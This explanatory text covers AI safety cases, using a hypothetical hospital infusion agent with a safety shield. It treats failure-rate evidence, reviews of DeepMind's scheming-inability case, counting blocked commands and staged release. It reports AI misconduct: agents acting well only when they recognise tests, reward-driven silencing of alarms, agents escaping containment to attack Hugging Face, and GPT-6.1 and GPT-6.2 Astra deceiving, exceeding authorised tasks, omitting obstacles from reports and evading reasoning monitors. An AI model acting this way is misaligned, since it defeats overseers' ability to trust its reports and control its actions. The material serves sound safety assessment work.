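The method also involves judging how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. An agent with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 30,000 tests, while one with a rate of 10⁻³ has almost no chance. Passing them all is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate over the higher one, unless the agent recognises the tests and behaves well for that reason.

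A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false. Developers must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. "The agent can switch the pump to standby" would be a defeater for the alarm shield, and the engineers could remove it by blocking that command too.

Combining the probabilities for a whole case is harder. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI system could not help people carry out serious cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95 per cent confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each. They doubted that developers could reach such figures, especially for judgements about the future.

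Confidence in an argument can be calculated by multiplying the confidences in its subclaims or by adding the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, because the calculated confidence always falls towards the top of the argument and largely ignores the argument's structure. Their new method distinguishes subclaims that address different concerns from subclaims that address the same concern in different ways, and confidence can rise in the second case. The requirement of 99.3 per cent may therefore be too pessimistic for an argument with several independent lines of evidence, but the new method doesn't help if they all depend on the same simulator.

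A single probability also doesn't show whether an assessor has mixed evidence or very little. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use three numbers that sum to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, these are usually r, s and 2, each divided by r + s + 2. Eight pieces for and none against give a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Eighty pieces for and 20 against give a belief of 0.78, a disbelief of 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.02. The hospital should collect more evidence in the first case and investigate the 20 failures in the second.

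Critics object that such numbers give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger, citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. But verbal estimates can also mislead, as when people interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure.

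Barrett and Fox's group tried to make the estimates more reproducible by having language models act as a panel of experts. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, though, and the models may share the same blind spots. The group found that the numbers were difficult to produce but that the process of producing them could improve the safety case, which seems the best use of the numbers. The hospital does not know whether its doubt about the tests is 1 per cent or 3, but at either figure, better evidence of transfer would help more than another million simulated infusions.

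### Reviews of AI safety cases

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its situation to do so, and that tests showed the model lacked these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after reviewing the case about one day a week for three months.

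The tests used proxy tasks in place of the harmful behaviour itself. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on those tasks. They found only weak support for the claim that matters, which is that the model lacked those abilities to a degree relevant in deployment. There was no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed, and it might do better with the tools and accumulated context available in real use.

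The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case involved concealment. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample because one accepted change was enough to cause enormous damage. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

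The reviewers also found more basic gaps. The published case didn't define severe harm, describe the whole system under assessment or specify what "internal deployment" covered. Google has about 185,000 employees, so the scope of internal deployment could greatly change the risk. However, the reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard. They also criticised its departures from the notation of Assurance 2.0, which one of them had helped to develop, but those criticisms matter less than the weak link between the tests and deployment.

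In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases more broadly. They object that one influential template for cyberattacks cites evidence for its claim of "no risk" of novel attacks without explaining why that evidence is sufficient. They also find the definitions of hazards inconsistent, leaving it unclear whether a model that pursues the wrong goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. They recommend identifying hazards early and keeping a log of them that records what developers did about each one and who accepted the remaining risk. For the infusion agent, the log would include the reward for closing alarms, which testers who saw only the finished agent might never examine.

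A person may also approve a sound safety case without understanding it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. Their example is an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and they took DeepMind's case as a starting point. They devised tests of understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers. They also note that companies building products on frontier models would benefit from safety cases for those models, which developers do not currently provide. A hospital that bought an agent built on such a model would also lack a safety case for the model.

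In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a case would be harder to make than one for a finished agent, because every update changes the policy and earlier test results may no longer apply. The argument would have to rely more on containment, the measures that keep the agent from affecting the outside world during training. If nothing is known about the agent, p is 1 and the two-channel bound is r, the probability that the containment is imperfect. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had found a way out of the isolation OpenAI intended for them, so a developer could not claim that the same containment was perfect. Feakins and colleagues would also object to treating training separately, since decisions made during training affect every later stage.

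### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer of the hospital's safety case, or of a similar one, can work through these questions:

1. What decision does the case support, and which versions of the agent, shield and pump does it cover?
2. What counts as a severe event, how many are tolerable, and per what unit?
3. How could the agent cause harm? Reviewers should make their own list before reading the developer's, so that they don't inherit its omissions.
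4. Do the test result and the proof concern the same failure?
5. Would an unsafe agent have failed these tests, even if it recognised them as tests?
6. What evidence supports the probability that the shield is imperfect, and does that figure allow for a wrong specification or an unguarded route?
7. What do the agent and the shield share, including sensors, requirements and developers? Did the agent train with the shield in place?
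8. What happens to the patient if the shield blocks a safe action?
9. Which assumption is most doubtful? What does the bound become if its doubt goes into x + (1 − x)p, and what limits the damage if the assumption is false?
10. Which defeaters remain open, and who accepted the risk?
11. Can the person who approves the agent explain the argument without help, and name a finding that would make them withdraw it?

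## Keeping the claim valid after release and retraining

Once the hospital approves the agent, a million real infusions a year provide little direct evidence of whether it meets the target. An agent that fails at exactly 10⁻⁷ per episode causes 0.1 severe events a year on average, so it has a 90 per cent chance of completing its first year without one. An agent with ten times that failure rate still has a 37 per cent chance. If the board began 90 per cent sure that it had the safer of these two agents, a year without a severe event would raise its confidence only to 96 per cent.

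A severe event in the first year would be stronger evidence, but not conclusive. Its probability is about 10 per cent if the agent meets the target and 63 per cent if the agent is ten times worse, so seeing one would lower the board's confidence from 90 to 58 per cent. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe the same problem for driverless vehicles. After an early accident, an assessor can't easily distinguish an acceptable vehicle that was unlucky from a much worse one. Bishop and his colleagues say their method does not yet solve this.

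The board's decision is easier if its 10⁻⁷ figure comes from the two-channel argument, which multiplies the agent's failure rate by the probability that the shield is imperfect. In that case, a severe event would mean that the shield has a flaw, which the experts gave a probability of only 10⁻³. After such an event, the hospital should stop using the agent at once, because an imperfect shield could let through up to 100 a year.

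### Counting blocked commands

The hospital can also check, within weeks, the two-channel argument's claim that the agent tries to silence an untreated alarm in at most 10⁻⁴ of infusions. If the claim is true, the shield should block such attempts in at most about 100 infusions a year. Chance would rarely take that number above 130, so 300 would refute the claim. If the shield is imperfect with probability 10⁻³, those 300 attempts would cause at most 0.3 severe events on average, so the hospital would probably discover the problem before any patient was harmed.

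The hospital should count the infusions in which the shield blocked a command rather than the total number of blocked commands, because an agent may repeat a command that the shield refuses. At about two such infusions a week, a clinician can review every case. Some of the blocks will be mistakes by the shield, for example when flow had resumed but the sensor was slow to register it.

Safety researchers call accidents "lagging indicators" and near misses "leading indicators". Bishop and colleagues note that the main difficulty with leading indicators is finding out how they relate to accidents. Here the two-channel formula gives that relation, but the count measures only the agent's half of the formula. It doesn't include alarms silenced by a route outside the shield, so the hospital still has to check separately that patients received the drug.

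The overall rate can also look acceptable when one ward is dangerous. Suppose 60 of the hospital's 100 blocks came from a ward with 2 per cent of the infusions. That ward's rate would be 3 × 10⁻³, thirty times the limit. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing safety-relevant machine-learning components, keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation.

A sudden fall in the count needs investigating too. If blocks had averaged two a week, a month without any would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 months. More likely, the log has stopped working or something on the wards has changed.

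### A test with a preset stopping rule

Staff who check the count every week need a rule for when to act. If each weekly check had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, an agent that met its limit would have a 93 per cent chance of setting off at least one in a year. A sequential test avoids this problem by using a rule, fixed in advance, that stays valid however often staff check the count.

Suppose the hospital wants to distinguish the claimed rate of 10⁻⁴ from a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. After n infusions, k of them with a block, the record is more probable at the higher rate than at the lower one by a factor of about

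ratio = 3ᵏ × e^(−0.0002n).

Each block triples the ratio, and each infusion lowers it slightly. Before release, the hospital fixes two limits:

- If the ratio reaches 100, it withdraws the agent.
- If the ratio falls to 1/100, it accepts the claim for now, resets the ratio to 1 and begins another round.

Any record that takes the ratio to 100 is at least 100 times as probable at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁴. If the agent's true rate is 10⁻⁴, the ratio therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100. By the same reasoning, a round has at most a 1 per cent chance of ending in acceptance if the true rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴.

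In this example, staff check the ratio every 20,000 infusions, or about once a week:

| Infusions so far | Infusions with a block | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 5 | 4.5 | Continue |
| 40,000 | 11 | 59 | Continue |
| 60,000 | 18 | 2,400 | Withdraw the agent |

If the shield again fails on at most 10⁻³ of attempts, the 18 attempts would cause at most 0.018 severe events on average. If staff updated the ratio after every block, an agent with a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would typically reach the upper limit after about 40,000 infusions, or two weeks. Using the same test on severe events, to distinguish a rate of 10⁻⁷ from 3 × 10⁻⁷, would require a thousand times as many infusions, which would take about 40 years.

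At the claimed rate, a round lasts about 19 days, so the hospital might wrongly withdraw an acceptable agent about once in five years. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 would reduce this to about once in fifty years, but detecting a bad agent would take about a week longer. The hospital must choose the limit before it sees any counts. It must also decide how to treat shared faults, because a network fault that caused blocks on 57 pumps would end the test immediately. It could count such a fault once and investigate it separately.

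### Staged release

The hospital can't count blocks on real infusions until the agent is treating patients, so it must first decide how many infusions to allow. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini warn that even a thorough assessment before operation may be wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima. Their 2022 paper shows how to limit each stage of a release according to the evidence so far.

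They ask how likely the system is to get through a limited future period without a mishap. Let P be the assessor's prior confidence that the system can never cause one, T the amount of mishap-free operation so far, and kT the amount planned next. Conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the stated belief, gives a probability of no mishap in the next stage of at least

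[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x],

where x is the value between 0 and 1 that makes the result smallest. It stands for the chance that a flawed system would have survived the first T. The worst case is a middling x, because a very bad system would already have failed and a nearly perfect one would probably survive the next stage too.

Bishop and colleagues call kT the "confidence horizon". For 95 per cent confidence in no mishap, they calculate these values:

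| Prior confidence that the system never fails | Size of the next stage, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 92 per cent | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 3 |
| 82 per cent | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 0.2 |
| 7 per cent | 0.04 |

The method also works approximately if the assessor is confident only that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question. Assessors need this weaker claim because nobody could be 90 per cent sure that a learned agent never fails. Suppose the board is 90 per cent confident that the agent and shield together fail in at most 10⁻⁸ of infusions. Failures at that rate would add at most 1 percentage point to the risk over the first million infusions, so a multiple of 3 is about right.

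The hospital could start with 1,000 infusions in which a nurse checks every alarm. The board classes a silenced alarm as severe even if a nurse catches it, so these infusions count in full. As long as no severe event occurs, the hospital can then run 3,000 more, followed by 12,000, 48,000, 192,000 and 768,000, for a total of just over a million. A board with 50 per cent prior confidence could add only a fifth to the total at each stage and would need 38 stages to reach a million.

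The board's prior confidence limits the risk of a severe event over the whole first million infusions to about 11 per cent, which is less than the sum of the risks of up to 5 per cent in each of the five stages. If the hospital withdraws the agent after the first event, this limit is close to the 0.1 events a year the board agreed to tolerate. A shared fault could cause several events at once, but few pumps would be running the agent in the early stages.

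The hospital should also consider the number of blocks when deciding whether to move to the next stage. At the claimed rate, an average of 0.4 of the first 4,000 infusions would have a block, and the chance of three or more would be below 1 per cent. Three blocks would therefore be a good reason to stop, even if no severe event had occurred.

The confidence horizon is an amount of operation, so it passes faster as more pumps use the agent. After a clean year and with a multiple of 3, the hospital could run another three million infusions, which would take it three years. If nine similar hospital groups also installed the agent, the ten together would use up that allowance in less than four months. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles operate on a restricted site for two years, and then ten more start each month, which cuts the horizon from ten years to ten months. If only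 three vehicles are added each month for the first year, the horizon is about 15 months.

Developers can also stage a release by user. OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers before widening access. Staging by user limits who can misuse the model, while the hospital's stages limit how many patients a faulty agent can harm.

### Evidence that survives retraining

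These calculations assume that neither the agent nor its use changes. Retraining produces a different policy, so the hospital has to start a new record. If developers retrained the agent every month, no version would complete more than about 83,000 infusions. The lowest bound that any one version's record could support would then be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, 360 times the target, however many years the hospital used the product. A supplier's update to an underlying language model also creates a new version, even if the hospital has changed nothing.

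Some of the other evidence carries over:

| Evidence | What happens after retraining |
|---|---|
| Failure-free tests | Testers start again from zero |
| Count of blocked infusions | Staff start again from zero |
| Proof of the shield | It stays valid if the shield, its world model and its interface are unchanged |
| Comparison of the simulator with the wards | It still applies to pumps and sensors, but the new agent may create situations that the old one never did |
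| Clinicians' labels | They stay correct for the episodes the clinicians checked, but may not cover new hacks |

The proof still holds after retraining because it applies to any policy that acts through the shield. But if the new version can also pause an alarm for two minutes, it could quiet the alarm without using the silence command, which is the only command the proof covers. Engineers therefore have to compare the commands available to the two versions. Even if the commands are identical, testers have to measure the new agent's rate of attempts before anyone uses the two-channel bound again.

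The old version's record can still help if somebody shows that the change did not make the agent less safe. Bishop and colleagues point out that an assessor could then treat the record as the new version's own, and any error would be on the cautious side. For example, a million clean infusions give the hospital 95 per cent confidence that the old agent's failure rate was at most 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the hospital is also 95 per cent confident that the new agent is no worse, it can be at least 90 per cent confident that the new agent's failure rate is within the same limit.

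The hard part is justifying confidence that the new agent is no worse. Developers could run both versions through the same 300,000 simulated infusions. If the old agent tried to silence untreated alarms at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per infusion, it would try about 30 times, and an agent twice as bad would try about 60 times. A difference that large would probably not be due to chance. But this comparison covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and the new agent may be worse in another way.

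### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model was more capable and less likely to leave difficult tasks unfinished, but it was also less safe. Internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

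The decision shows that comparing versions can stop a release even when a company has commercial reasons to go ahead. It also shows why a developer should not assume that a more capable version is at least as safe. However, outsiders can't judge how strict the comparison was. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse in two safety evaluations that the original report did not identify.

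OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1, so OpenAI does not seem to have fully solved the problem. The comparison is with GPT-6, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

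GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The simple model of evaluation awareness gives this argument some support. If the share of tests that an agent recognised rose from 20 to 50 per cent, the same failure rate in tests would mean a 60 per cent higher failure rate in use. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real shares for either model.

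OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Like a shield, this restriction applies to any policy that training produces, so evidence that it works can carry over from one version to the next.

OpenAI's documents for other releases separate evidence in much the same way. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate evaluations of whether a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the approach to safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for earlier versions. Reusing an earlier argument is reasonable for a filter outside the model, but much less so for a safeguard that depends on the model's own behaviour.

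Comparing versions also requires running them on the same tests. When OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the updated evaluations to that model's system card. The hospital would likewise have to retest the earlier version whenever it improved its simulator.

Even with identical tests, "no worse than the last version" is a risky standard if it allows small increases in the failure rate. Ten releases that each raised the rate by 10 per cent would multiply it by about 2.6. The hospital should therefore hold every version to the original limits. It should also keep the last approved version ready to reinstall, because that version's test record still applies if the wards have not changed.
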